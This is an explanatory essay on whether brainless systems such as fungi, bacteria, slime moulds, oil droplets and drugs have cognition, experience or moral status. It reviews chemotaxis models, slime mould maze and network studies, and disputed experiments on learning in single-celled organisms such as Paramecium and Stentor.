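# Can fungi, microbes and drugs have minds? Consciousness and moral status in simple systems

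## What does it mean to ask whether a fungus, a microbe or a drug has a mind?

Asking whether simple systems have minds means asking whether organisms without a nervous system, such as fungi, bacteria and slime moulds, have experiences of any kind, and whether they could matter morally for their own sake. Microbiologists, comparative psychologists and philosophers work on this question. Some belong to a research programme called basal cognition, which looks for the evolutionary roots of animal cognition in simple and often brainless organisms. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) acknowledge in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* that philosophers and scientists have met the programme with a fair amount of scepticism. Opinions differ more widely on whether these organisms have experiences. The psychologist Arthur Reber and his colleagues hold that every living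 cell is conscious. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Cell consciousness* that there is no evidence of consciousness in bacteria, sponges, plants or fungi, and that most neuroscientists think it requires a brain of some complexity. The discussion also includes drugs, although they are not alive.

The question arises with *Phanerochaete velutina*, a wood-rotting fungus that grows out of dead wood as a mesh of fine threads and colonises other wood it reaches. In *Ecological memory and relocation decisions in fungal mycelial networks*, Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy (2019) let it spread across soil from one block of beech to another, then moved the old block to a fresh tray. The fungus usually grew out of the old block again if the new block had been small, but seldom did if the new block had been much larger, which suggests that in those cases it had abandoned the old block almost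 completely. The researchers call this a "decision" to migrate, and they credit the fungus with "a primitive intelligence with decision-making ability and memory".

The word "decides" is harmless as shorthand for what happens: the living material moves if the new block of wood is above a certain size, and some of it stays behind if the block is smaller. Fukasawa and colleagues look for the cause in how the fungus uses nutrients, since it needs phosphorus and other scarce nutrients to occupy a large piece of wood. *Foraging strategies of fungal mycelial networks* (Fukasawa and Ishii, 2023) later summarises the finding without mentioning decisions: the network starts to migrate if the new wood is large enough, and otherwise does not. But "decides" also has its everyday sense, in which a person weighs two options and is aware of doing so. The researchers measured whether threads grew back and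 how much soil they covered, and those measurements would be the same whether or not the fungus felt anything.

Other terms are used just as loosely. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, point out that neuroscientists use "decision-making" for the accumulation of evidence, while behavioural ecologists use it for trade-offs that affect survival and reproduction. They warn that too loose a definition would include every reflex, while too strict a definition, based on humans, would cause researchers to miss decision-making in organisms that are organised differently. Parise, De Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental approach to study foraging memory in ectomycorrhizal mycelium*, define memory as the capacity of any system to encode information about the past and recall it later. This is a sensible definition for experiments,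 but it means that passing a memory test does not by itself show that a system has experiences.

### Four questions in place of one

Asking whether something has a mind combines at least four questions: whether it responds to its surroundings, whether it processes information, whether it has experiences, and whether it matters morally. Familiar cases show that answering yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

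An old-fashioned thermostat responds to temperature. When the room cools, a metal strip bends, closes a switch and starts the boiler. The thermostat keeps no record of earlier temperatures and doesn't weigh one factor against another, so calling this information processing stretches the phrase. A chess program clearly does process information. It stores positions, works through possible continuations, scores them and selects a move. But its skill at chess is no reason to think that it enjoys winning or experiences anything.

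The third case is a human patient under general anaesthesia, who may still jerk a limb when the surgeon cuts. Nerves have detected the injury, the spinal cord has relayed the signal and a muscle has contracted, all without the patient feeling the cut. A protective movement therefore does not by itself show pain, even in a creature that is certainly capable of it. The patient also matters morally throughout the operation, so moral status cannot depend only on what someone is feeling at the moment.

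### The terms

The standard definition of experience, or phenomenal consciousness, comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. An organism is conscious if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". Here, "what it is like" means how it is for the subject, not what it resembles. Bats perceive mainly by sonar, and a scientist could learn a great deal about a bat's nervous system without learning how sonar is for the bat. A fungus raises a more basic doubt, because there may be nothing that it is like to be one. The definition doesn't provide a test for whether an organism is conscious. Nagel thought that experience occurs at many levels of animal life, that nobody can be sure of it in the simpler organisms, and that it is very hard to say in general what counts as evidence.

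Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, which are experiences that feel good or bad to whoever has them. Thirst feels bad and relief feels good, but a glimpse of grey wall may feel neither. Robinson and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any raw experience, sensory or emotional. Reber's group treats "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and "intelligence" as near-synonyms. Robinson and colleagues rightly object that this erases distinctions the argument depends on. Someone who has shown that a cell is cognitive would then seem to have shown that it feels, when they have only replaced one word with another.

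Cognition is taking in, storing and using information to guide behaviour. The definition comes from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who applied it to animals, and Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, extends it to microbes. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023) argues that organisms without brains face much the same problems as animals and stand to gain as much from detecting, storing and learning from information, so it is odd to reserve the word for the minority with nervous systems. Robinson and colleagues reject cellular consciousness but accept this broad definition of cognition; their only objection is to counting every response as cognition. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) uses "intelligence" more narrowly, for flexible problem solving where more than one response is available, and adds that neither cognition nor intelligence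 in these senses implies phenomenal consciousness.

Bacteria illustrate the gap between cognition and experience. Many swim towards food by chemotaxis, which is movement guided by a chemical. The cell compares the current concentration around it with the concentration shortly before, which requires a brief record of the past, and adjusts its swimming accordingly. This is at least a candidate for cognition. According to Robinson and colleagues, a few molecular reactions account for the whole process, and a relatively simple system of differential equations describes them, "leaving no place for consciousness". The equations explain how the cell steers, but it is less clear whether they also exclude experience, since human choices presumably have mechanisms too.

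Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, describe the same gap as one between sensing and feeling. Bacteria and plants sense and respond in ways that intelligently serve their survival. On this view, however, they do not know that they have sensed anything, because an organism without a nervous system cannot form images of its own condition. Unlike the bare distinction between sensing and feeling, this explanation is a theory of what experience requires and needs its own evidence.

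Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. In a thin sense, a system has agency if it regulates itself and steers towards some conditions and away from others, as a swimming bacterium does. In a thicker sense, an agent makes choices and can have reasons for them, whether or not it can state them. Robinson and colleagues use this thicker sense when they write that an individual bacterium does not make a choice, because its current state determines what it does. People who argue over whether a microbe is "really" an agent often use the two different senses without noticing.

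The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as mattering morally for one's own sake. Someone who burns a painting may wrong its owner, or everyone who would have looked at it, but not the painting. Likewise, a forester may have excellent reasons to protect a wood-rotting fungus because the forest depends on it to recycle nutrients, but those reasons need not be for the fungus's own sake. Nothing can go well or badly for a painting or a car, so neither has interests or any claim on anyone, according to *Moral Status*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press. Philosophers disagree about which things do have interests. They ask whether animals, trees, species, ecosystems and human beings who have permanently lost consciousness have moral status, so including sentience in the definition would beg the question.

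### Why nobody can simply look

Experience differs from the other items in this vocabulary because only the one who has it can access it directly. I usually know that I am in pain without consulting evidence, but I have to infer that you are in pain from what you say and do. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and better instruments would not remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer's argument that "telepathy is no better than the telephone", because if I came to have your experience, it would then be mine and not yours.

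The traditional answer is an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill stated in the nineteenth century. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when feelings cause my behaviour, so they probably have feelings too. Critics object that the argument generalises from a single case and that nobody could check its conclusion. Few people outside philosophy worry about these objections when the argument is applied to humans, because humans resemble each other so closely. The fungus hardly resembles us at all, since it has no body like ours and its behaviour matches human behaviour only under a very abstract description, such as "leaves a poor supply of food for a better one".

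The philosopher Alec Hyslop defends a more careful version of the argument. Similar behaviour can have quite different causes, so it is risky to infer a feeling from your behaviour. It is safer to reason from cause to effect. Certain physical states of my body cause my feelings, so similar states of your body should cause similar feelings. This works well for other people and reasonably well for other mammals, but it gives us very little reason to think either that a mycelium has feelings or that it doesn't. Too few of its physical states resemble those of a human brain to support the conclusion that it has feelings, and the lack of resemblance is evidence against feelings only if nothing other than a brain could produce them.

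Many philosophers now prefer to argue from the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons, which they cannot see, because electrons explain what they can see. Similarly, one may believe in another's mind because it explains the other's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one advantage of this argument, which is that it can apply to species whose behaviour and feelings are unlike our own. To credit the fungus with feelings this way, one would have to find something in its behaviour that the flow of nutrients and the growth of threads leave unexplained, and that feelings would explain better. Even then, behaviour alone may not be enough. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk argues that it supports belief in another mind only when combined with what one knows from one's own case.

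All these routes start from humans or, strictly, from oneself. Humans are the only creatures whose consciousness is beyond serious doubt, and they can report on it. Robinson and colleagues conclude that any search must use humans as the reference point, by finding features that accompany the most basic forms of experience in people and then looking for these markers elsewhere. They concede that this could bias the search against conscious species unlike us. The bias is hard to avoid, because without any human reference point we could not tell which features matter.

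### The systems in question

A bacterium is a single cell without a nucleus, usually a few thousandths of a millimetre long. Proteins in the membrane around the cell bind chemicals from outside and set off reactions inside. A ciliate, such as *Paramecium*, is also a single cell, but it has a nucleus, is large enough to see as a speck with the naked eye, and swims by beating the many tiny hairs on its surface. It is physically much more complex than a bacterium, and some of the oldest claims about learning in single cells concern ciliates.

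The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei. It spreads over a surface as a network of tubes. It looks rather like a fungus and also digests food outside its body, but it belongs to a different branch of life and can engulf its food as well. A fungal mycelium is a network of threads called hyphae, with no centre that receives signals from every part. In species such as *Phanerochaete velutina*, the hyphae bundle together into cords that carry water and nutrients between pieces of wood, sometimes across many metres of forest floor.

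Researchers also study droplets, such as oil in water, that move by themselves when chemical reactions make their surface tension uneven. These droplets have no genes and do not repair themselves. They are a useful comparison because if a droplet can do something that looks clever when a cell does it, that behavior alone is poor evidence of a mind.

A drug molecule does less than any of these. It senses nothing, has no metabolism and does not regulate itself. Morphine affects an animal only because it fits receptors on the animal's cells. Pharmacologists call drugs "agents" only in the sense that drugs cause effects. By the definitions above, a drug molecule has neither cognition nor agency, and since nothing can go well or badly for it, it has no interests to respect.

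Drugs still enter the debate in three roles. First, they cause behaviour, sometimes to the benefit of another organism. Robinson and colleagues describe how the opium poppy stores morphine and codeine in specialised cells. When a grazing animal breaks these cells open, the drugs sedate it, which limits further damage to the plant. The plant benefits from this, but the drug molecules have nothing to gain or lose.

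Drugs can also be used to test for consciousness. Anaesthetics abolish consciousness in people, so it is natural to try them on organisms whose consciousness is in doubt. Plants respond to them, and the effect is reversible. Reber's group asks why a species that feels no pain should be sensitive to compounds that block pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that plant cells contain some of the same molecular targets as animal cells, whether or not plants feel anything.

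Finally, some people who take psychedelic drugs such as DMT or psilocybin report that they met another mind, and a few believe it belonged to the drug, or to the plant or mushroom the drug came from. In these cases, at least, the person who took the drug certainly had an experience, but it remains an open question whether another mind was present.

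## How do bacteria, slime moulds and droplets find their way without a brain?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* travels towards food although it cannot steer. It swims with one to eight flagella, long filaments that motors in the cell membrane spin about a hundred times a second. *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* explains that when all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and push the cell forwards in a "run". If any motor turns clockwise, its filament leaves the bundle and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a random new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015).

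The cell finds food by changing how soon it tumbles. When the concentration of an attractant is rising, it tumbles later than usual, so runs toward the attractant last longer than runs away from it. Each new direction is still random, but over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient.

### From receptor to motor

A short chain of proteins controls the tumbling. Receptors in the cell membrane form pairs, the pairs form groups of three, and a linking protein attaches these groups to an enzyme called CheA. CheA is a kinase that attaches phosphate to a small messenger protein, CheY, which diffuses through the cell to the motors. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes how CheY with phosphate binds to a motor and makes it more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another enzyme keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal fades unless CheA renews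 it.

An attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, interrupts this chain by binding to a receptor, which changes shape and suppresses CheA. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors keep turning anticlockwise and the run continues. A repellent has the opposite effect.

This chain alone would guide the cell poorly. In a uniformly rich broth, the attractant would suppress CheA permanently, and the cell would keep swimming straight even when it was leaving the best spot. To climb a gradient, the cell needs to respond to whether the concentration is rising, whatever its level.

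### Why the cell compares now with a moment ago

A bacterium could in principle compare the concentration at its front with that at its back, but Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that this would be difficult. In a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, a small volume near either end would hold about 60 molecules of attractant, and that number would vary by about eight through chance. This random variation would be more than a thousand times larger than the difference the cell had to detect.

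They then tested the alternative on *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli* that swims in the same way. Their apparatus mixed the bacteria into a new solution within a fifth of a second, leaving the attractant evenly concentrated. A cell that compared front with back would have found no difference and swum normally. Instead, when the concentration jumped from zero, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, and for some increases the effect lasted up to five minutes. When the concentration dropped to about a quarter of what it had been, they tumbled repeatedly and recovered after about 12 seconds. Two observers who did not know which change had been made identified it correctly in all 15 trials.

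The bacteria were therefore responding to a concentration that no longer existed around them. Comparing over time also makes the measurement easier, because a swimming cell covers many times its own length between readings. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) measured how far back the comparison reaches in *E. coli*. The last second counts positively, the three seconds before it count negatively, and the cell responds to the difference.

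Some bacteria work differently. Wheeler, Foster and Durham (2024), in *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can pull itself along surfaces with hair-like appendages. While crawling, it sensed the gradient across its own body and ignored changes in concentration over time.

### A memory that resets itself

*E. coli* records the recent past in methyl groups, small chemical tags on its receptors. The enzyme CheR adds the tags and CheB removes them. The tags make a receptor more likely to activate CheA, whereas bound attractant makes it less likely to. Binding acts almost at once, but methylation takes seconds to adjust to a weak stimulus and minutes for a strong one. The number of tags therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the current concentration. CheA's activity depends on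 the balance between the two.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed how this arrangement can return the cell to its normal rate of tumbling at any background concentration. They assumed that CheR adds tags at a constant rate, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. In its simplest form, which holds when activity is low, the model is:

dm/dt = V_R − V_B·a

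Here *m* is the level of methylation, *a* is the activity of the receptors and their kinase, V_R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, and V_B sets how fast CheB removes them for a given activity. Methylation stops changing when tags are added and removed at the same rate, which happens when *a* = V_R/V_B. The attractant concentration does not appear in this expression, so activity always returns to the same value. In the full model, removal levels off at high activity, but the conclusion is the same.

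The following table uses invented numbers to show how this works. Let V_R be 0.1 per second and V_B be 0.2 per second, which gives a resting activity of 0.5. Suppose also that each unit of methylation raises activity by one unit, and that a dose of attractant lowers activity by 0.4 and then stays in the water.

| Time | Activity *a* | Methylation *m* | Change in *m* per second |
|---|---|---|---|
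| Before the attractant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Just after it arrives | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08 |
| 5 seconds later | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.10 − 0.07 = +0.03 |
| 10 seconds later | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.10 − 0.09 = +0.01 |
| 20 seconds later | 0.49 | 1.39 | about 0 |

During the first few seconds activity is low, so the cell tumbles less and keeps going. After 20 seconds it is tumbling almost normally again, although the attractant is still there. Methylation remains 0.39 above its old level, and this increase is the cell's record of the higher concentration. If the attractant now disappears, activity jumps to about 0.9 and the cell tumbles more than usual until CheB has removed the extra methyl groups.

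Earlier models had achieved the same result only with precisely chosen reaction rates, but Barkai and Leibler's model tolerates much more variation. When they randomly doubled or halved all the rates and enzyme concentrations, over 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied a great deal, as it does between genetically identical bacteria. In the model, this variation is due to chance, because a cell contains so few CheR molecules that the number differs noticeably from one cell to the next. Robinson and colleagues also trace individual differences between bacteria to random variation in protein levels.

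Krembel and colleagues tested the role of the tags by building 16 versions of a receptor that normally has four methylation sites, each with a different combination of sites blocked. With all four sites working, the bacteria responded to concentrations across a nearly ten-thousandfold range, and each blocked site narrowed this range about tenfold on average. On soft agar with a gradient of attractant, colonies with the intact receptor spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it, while colonies with all four sites blocked spread equally far in both directions.

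*E. coli* navigates with very little information. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, report that a typical cell in a centimetre-long gradient obtains about 0.01 bits per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the cell needs about 100 seconds to collect one bit. They also calculate that in shallow gradients *E. coli* captures little more than one per cent of the information a perfect detector could get from the molecules that reach the cell's surface, mainly because the cell's own signalling proteins are so noisy.

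Losing information slows the cell less than one might expect. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, notes that a simulated cell that used all the available information climbed the gradient only a few times faster. According to *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), much of the noise cancels out over many runs. Reliable progress towards a goal is therefore weak evidence that an organism has a detailed picture of its surroundings.

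### How a slime mould finds the shortest path

A bacterium has to travel to find out what lies ahead, but the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can grow to tens of centimetres and occupy every part of a maze at once. In *Intelligence* (2000), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth reported that it could find the shortest route between two points in a labyrinth. A follow-up, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), describes how. The slime mould began as a sheet that filled the maze, and the researchers placed food at two points. The parts in dead ends shrank, and eventually only a single tube remained, joining the two pieces of food by the shortest route.

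The slime mould started with every possible route and lost all but one, whereas a person or a rat explores a maze one corridor at a time and remembers wrong turnings. *Slime mould solves maze in one pass ... assisted by gradient of chemo-attractants* (Adamatzky, 2011) showed that the mould can also find its way from a single starting point by following chemicals spreading from the food.

Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, set a harder task. They made a map, about 17 centimetres wide, of the Tokyo region, put food at 36 points representing cities, and started the slime mould at Tokyo. It spread over most of the land and then thinned out, leaving a network of tubes connecting the food after 26 hours. In some trials the researchers shone light on the areas representing mountains, lakes and sea, because the slime mould avoids bright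 light.

The real railway was about 1.8 times as long as the shortest possible network between the cities. The slime mould's networks averaged 1.75 times that length, though they varied considerably. Typical travel distances between cities were equally short in both. The railway was less vulnerable to damage. A single break would cut off part of it in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for slime mould networks grown with the light pattern and 20 per cent for those grown without it.

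A feedback between the flow in a tube and its width can account for networks of this kind. The tubes contract rhythmically and push fluid through the network. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen, and those that carry little shrink. Tero and colleagues turned this into two equations for each tube:

Q = D·(p₁ − p₂)/L

dD/dt = f(|Q|) − D

The first equation gives the flow *Q* through a tube of length *L* when the pressures at its ends are p₁ and p₂. *D* is the tube's conductivity, or how easily fluid passes through it. The second equation gives the change in conductivity over time. The term f(|Q|) increases with the flow, regardless of direction, and makes the tube widen, while −D makes it shrink. Without flow, the tube gradually disappears.

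Suppose that two equally wide tubes join the same two points and one is twice as long. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the shorter tube carries twice as much fluid and becomes wider than the other. The gap grows quickly because a tube's flow at a given pressure increases with the fourth power of its radius, so doubling the radius lets it carry 16 times as much fluid. The shorter tube takes more and more of the flow until the longer one withers, without any part of the organism having to measure either route.

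In a computer simulation, these rules produced networks much like the slime mould's and the railway's. With other settings, the simulation achieved a better balance between reliability and total length than either. This shows that a system can produce such networks without a plan or a view of the whole map. It does not prove that the slime mould follows these exact equations, and the 2001 maze study offered an explanation based on interacting rhythms in the cell.

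The experimenters also contributed to the result. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe a slime mould in a maze as a hybrid system, because the walls restrict its growth to a few routes and the researchers decide where the food goes. The walls help turn ordinary growth into something an observer recognises as solving a puzzle, although they do not reveal the answer. The Tokyo map also depended on the researchers, who used food to represent cities and light to represent mountains.

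### An oil droplet in a maze

A drop of oil can get through a maze too. Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, placed a source of acid at one exit of a maze and found that droplets travelled to it by the shortest path. *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010) describes the set-up. The channels were a millimetre wide and contained an alkaline solution. The acid source was a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid, and a droplet of mineral oil mixed with a fatty acid started from another opening.

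Surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface behave like a stretched skin, drives the droplet. The droplet releases its fatty acid into the solution around it. Where the solution is alkaline, the fatty acid loses a hydrogen ion and lowers the surface tension. Nearer the gel, where the solution is more acidic, more of the fatty acid keeps that ion and the tension stays higher. This difference in tension sets up a flow that carries the droplet towards the exit.

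Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, showed that a maze can be solved even without a droplet. They dissolved the fatty acid in the water throughout the maze and sprinkled dye at the entrance. The flow carried the dye along the shortest path in about ten seconds in simple mazes, and within a minute in a maze based on the streets of central Budapest. The acid reaches the entrance by every open route, but its gradient is steepest along the shortest one, so the flow is strongest there and the dye makes that route visible. Some of the dye drifted into dead ends, and over time it also marked the longer routes.

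*Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010) reports the researchers' suggestion that the droplet experiment could serve as a model for cancer drugs that move along acid gradients, since tumours are more acidic than healthy tissue. Such a drug would have no more of an aim than the dye does, even though it would appear to seek out its target.

### What the droplet lacks

The bacterium uses a gradient of attractant, the slime mould a gradient of pressure in its tubes, and the droplet a gradient of acidity. All three also involve feedback. The bacterium's swimming changes the concentration it meets next, the slime mould's flow reshapes the tubes that carry it, and the droplet sheds fatty acid, which changes the surface tension around it.

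Past events also leave a trace in all three systems. The bacterium's trace is in its methyl groups, the slime mould's is in the widths of its tubes, and the droplet's is mostly in the pattern of acid in the surrounding water. Macnab and Koshland's bacteria carried their record into a new solution, whereas a droplet moved to a fresh maze would leave the old pattern behind, so it is a stretch to say that the droplet remembers anything. The slime mould does carry a physical record, but whether it can learn in a stricter sense is a question for other experiments.

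Solé and colleagues treat cognition as a matter of degree instead of dividing systems into those that have it and those that lack it. They arrange brainless systems along three axes, which represent the complexity of their spatial organisation, information processing and development. None of the axes represents experience, and they have no units, so positions are relative. The systems include bacteria, single-celled predators, slime moulds, organoids (miniature organs grown in the laboratory) and small "bots" built from living cells. Large regions of the space are empty, which the researchers attribute partly to the accidents of evolution and partly to what laboratories can build.

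The clearest difference between the droplet and the two organisms is that the organisms maintain themselves. A bacterium uses the food it reaches to rebuild its receptors, enzymes and motors, which help it reach more food. The food a slime mould finds nourishes the same tissue that forms its tubes. The droplet uses up its fatty acid as it moves and cannot make more. Solé and colleagues use this difference to define agency. They count a system as an agent to the extent that its continued existence depends on what it does. By that standard, a swimming bacterium has some agency, while a droplet that reaches the acid is no better off than one that gets stuck.

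Self-maintenance may not be enough for cognition. Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017), in *Slime mould*, argue that cognition also requires a control system that can vary independently of the basic metabolism it regulates, and they count bacterial chemotaxis as an example. They also attribute "protoconsciousness" to slime moulds, but they define consciousness as a higher level of information processing, which need not involve experience.

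## Can a single cell learn?

*E. coli* keeps a record of the past few seconds in its methyl groups, but overwrites it as it swims. Learning needs a change that lasts longer. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) define learning as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. They admit that this definition also covers growing up and changes in motivation, so experimenters usually test for habituation, sensitisation or associative learning, which are more specific.

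Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate about a millimetre long, anchors itself to the bottom of a pond and filters food from the water. A tap on the surface beneath it makes it contract into a ball, and it cannot feed until it stretches out again. After many taps it usually stays extended. A tired cell would do the same, so experimenters have to rule out fatigue, for example by applying a different stimulus. A tired cell should respond weakly to that as well, whereas a habituated cell may respond fully, and the new stimulus may even restore its response to the old one. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard list of ten signs of habituation, which includes both effects.

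In sensitisation, a strong or repeated stimulus makes later responses stronger. An experimenter needs a comparison group of undisturbed cells to show this, because responsiveness can also change for other reasons.

In associative learning, an organism learns that one event predicts another or that an action has a certain result. In Pavlovian conditioning, the best-known form, a stimulus that had no effect at first comes to trigger a response because it reliably signals food or harm. Testing for this requires a control group of cells that receive the same two stimuli at unrelated times. If the control cells respond just as much, the food or shocks have merely sensitised them. Experimenters who use food or chemicals must also make sure that no trace remains in the dish for the cells to follow.

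Ciliates in narrow tubes can seem to learn the way out when they haven't. With practice, they escaped faster by swimming downwards, but Hinkle and Wood found in 1994 that *Stentor* swam downwards more and more often even when the exit was at the top.

### Beatrice Gelber's wire

Beatrice Gelber carried out the most systematic early work on associative learning in single cells. She began a graduate degree in psychology at Indiana University in the late 1940s and trained *Paramecium aurelia* alongside her thesis research on muscle contraction. She asked whether the cells would learn to approach a wire that repeatedly brought them bacteria, which they eat.

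In experiments she published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into the culture, coating it with bacteria on every third training trial. Before and after training, she dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. The count rose for trained cells, but not for untrained cells or cells that had met only a clean wire. Familiarity with the wire therefore couldn't explain the increase, though the bacteria alone could have caused it, because neither comparison group had received any.

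Gelber then moved to the University of Chicago, where she found that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. This suggests that they detected the wire by light. It also counts against the idea that leftover food attracted them, since bacteria would release the same chemicals in the dark. The cells still responded three hours after training if she spaced the trials out, but not if she ran them close together. Many animals, including bees and humans, also remember better after spaced training.

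The psychologist Donald Jensen argued in 1957 that the training had changed the dish rather than the cells. After training, he found large numbers of bacteria in fluid sampled near the wire, but not in fluid from further away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Jensen answered that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. In 1958 Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same result, but the response vanished when they stirred the dish vigorously right after the last training trial. Most later reviewers who mentioned Gelber's work dismissed it.

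Gershman and colleagues revisited the dispute in 2021. Psychologists had learned since the 1950s that repeated pairings are not enough for conditioning, and that food must also be more likely when the signal is present than when it is absent. Jensen's high concentrations may have left so much food everywhere that it was no more likely at the wire than elsewhere. Vigorous stirring would also have broken the link between wire and food, so the cells may have unlearned the association. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning".

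That verdict seems too strong. A single stir gives the cells very little opportunity to unlearn something, and the simpler explanation, that they had gathered around leftover bacteria, predicts the same result. But Katz and Deterline did not check what vigorous stirring does to *Paramecium*. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze just after being shaken. A more direct test would be to wash the trained cells and offer them a new wire in fresh fluid.

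The dispute was also about what sort of creature *Paramecium* is. Jensen saw it as a blind filter feeder that bumps into food by chance, as an earthworm does, and thought Gelber had borrowed her concepts from the study of much more capable animals. Gershman told The Scientist that the idea of learning in single cells "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists. According to McGivernLab's *Events* page, which announces a November 2026 workshop, it remains unresolved whether experiments designed for animals suit microbes at all.

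### Shocks and taps

A 1979 experiment by Hennessey and colleagues avoids the problem of leftover food. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes how the researchers played *Paramecium* a four-second tone and gave it an electric shock during the last two seconds. After two or three sessions, about half or more of the cells jerked backwards or turned when they heard the tone alone, and they still did so 24 hours later. The response faded when the tone was repeated without the shock, and it returned after retraining.

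Shocks might change the water or make the cells respond more to everything (sensitisation). Hennessey and colleagues therefore gave other cells tones and shocks at unrelated times, and these cells did not learn to avoid the tone. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, accepts that the experiment ruled out sensitisation. This makes it better evidence than Gelber's, although other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results.

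The newest evidence comes from *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus* (2026), in which the Harvard researchers Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman paired a weak tap with a strong one. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they worked with a few dozen cells in dishes. The weak tap alone made few of them contract. In the pairing experiment, the researchers gave the strong tap one second after the weak one and repeated the pair every 45 seconds, the time *Stentor* takes to stretch out again. Over the first ten or so pairings, the cells began to contract at the weak tap, then this response gradually faded.

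Habituation only lowers responses, so it cannot explain the rise, though it may explain the later decline. Sensitisation could produce a rise, since strong taps might make a cell more responsive to any tap. If the cells had learned an association, their responses would rise more than those of cells given the same numbers of weak and strong taps at unrelated times. Gershman told Refractor that the result was a surprise because nobody had found associative learning in *Stentor* before, and that the evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. This is more cautious than the 2021 assessment of Gelber's work.

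Amoebas may also be able to learn. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, cites experiments in which amoebas learned to find food by its position in an electric field. But conditioning can be hard to reproduce even in animals with a brain. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes an attempt to repeat the light-and-shock experiments that once made flatworms famous. The researchers also tried weak ultraviolet light as the signal for a shock, and 18 worms of the species used in the earlier experiments showed no increase in responses over five blocks of training.

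### How *Stentor* comes to ignore a tap

The evidence for habituation in *Stentor* is stronger. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because Wood found in 1969 that habituation depends on how many taps a cell receives, not on how often it contracts. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Ramdas et al., 2026) adds indirect support, since cells that contracted more readily at the start did not habituate faster.

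*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside the cell when *Stentor* habituates. The researchers treated *Stentor* with cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Such drugs usually impair the formation of lasting memories in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster with them.

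This suggests that the cell stores the memory by altering proteins it already has. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), each jolt appears to let calcium into the cell. The calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII, which attaches chemical tags to certain proteins. These tags seem to make the cell less sensitive to the next jolt. The tagged proteins may include the cell's touch receptors, but the researchers have not yet confirmed this. Neurons also use CaMKII to adjust how sensitive their surface receptors are.

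Faster habituation alone would be weak evidence, since a cell harmed by the drugs might also respond less. However, the researchers also measured gene activity and protein levels, and used drugs to trace the steps. It is less clear why blocking protein production should speed up habituation. Gadye's *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* includes the suggestion that the cell can then use more energy for tagging, but this is a guess.

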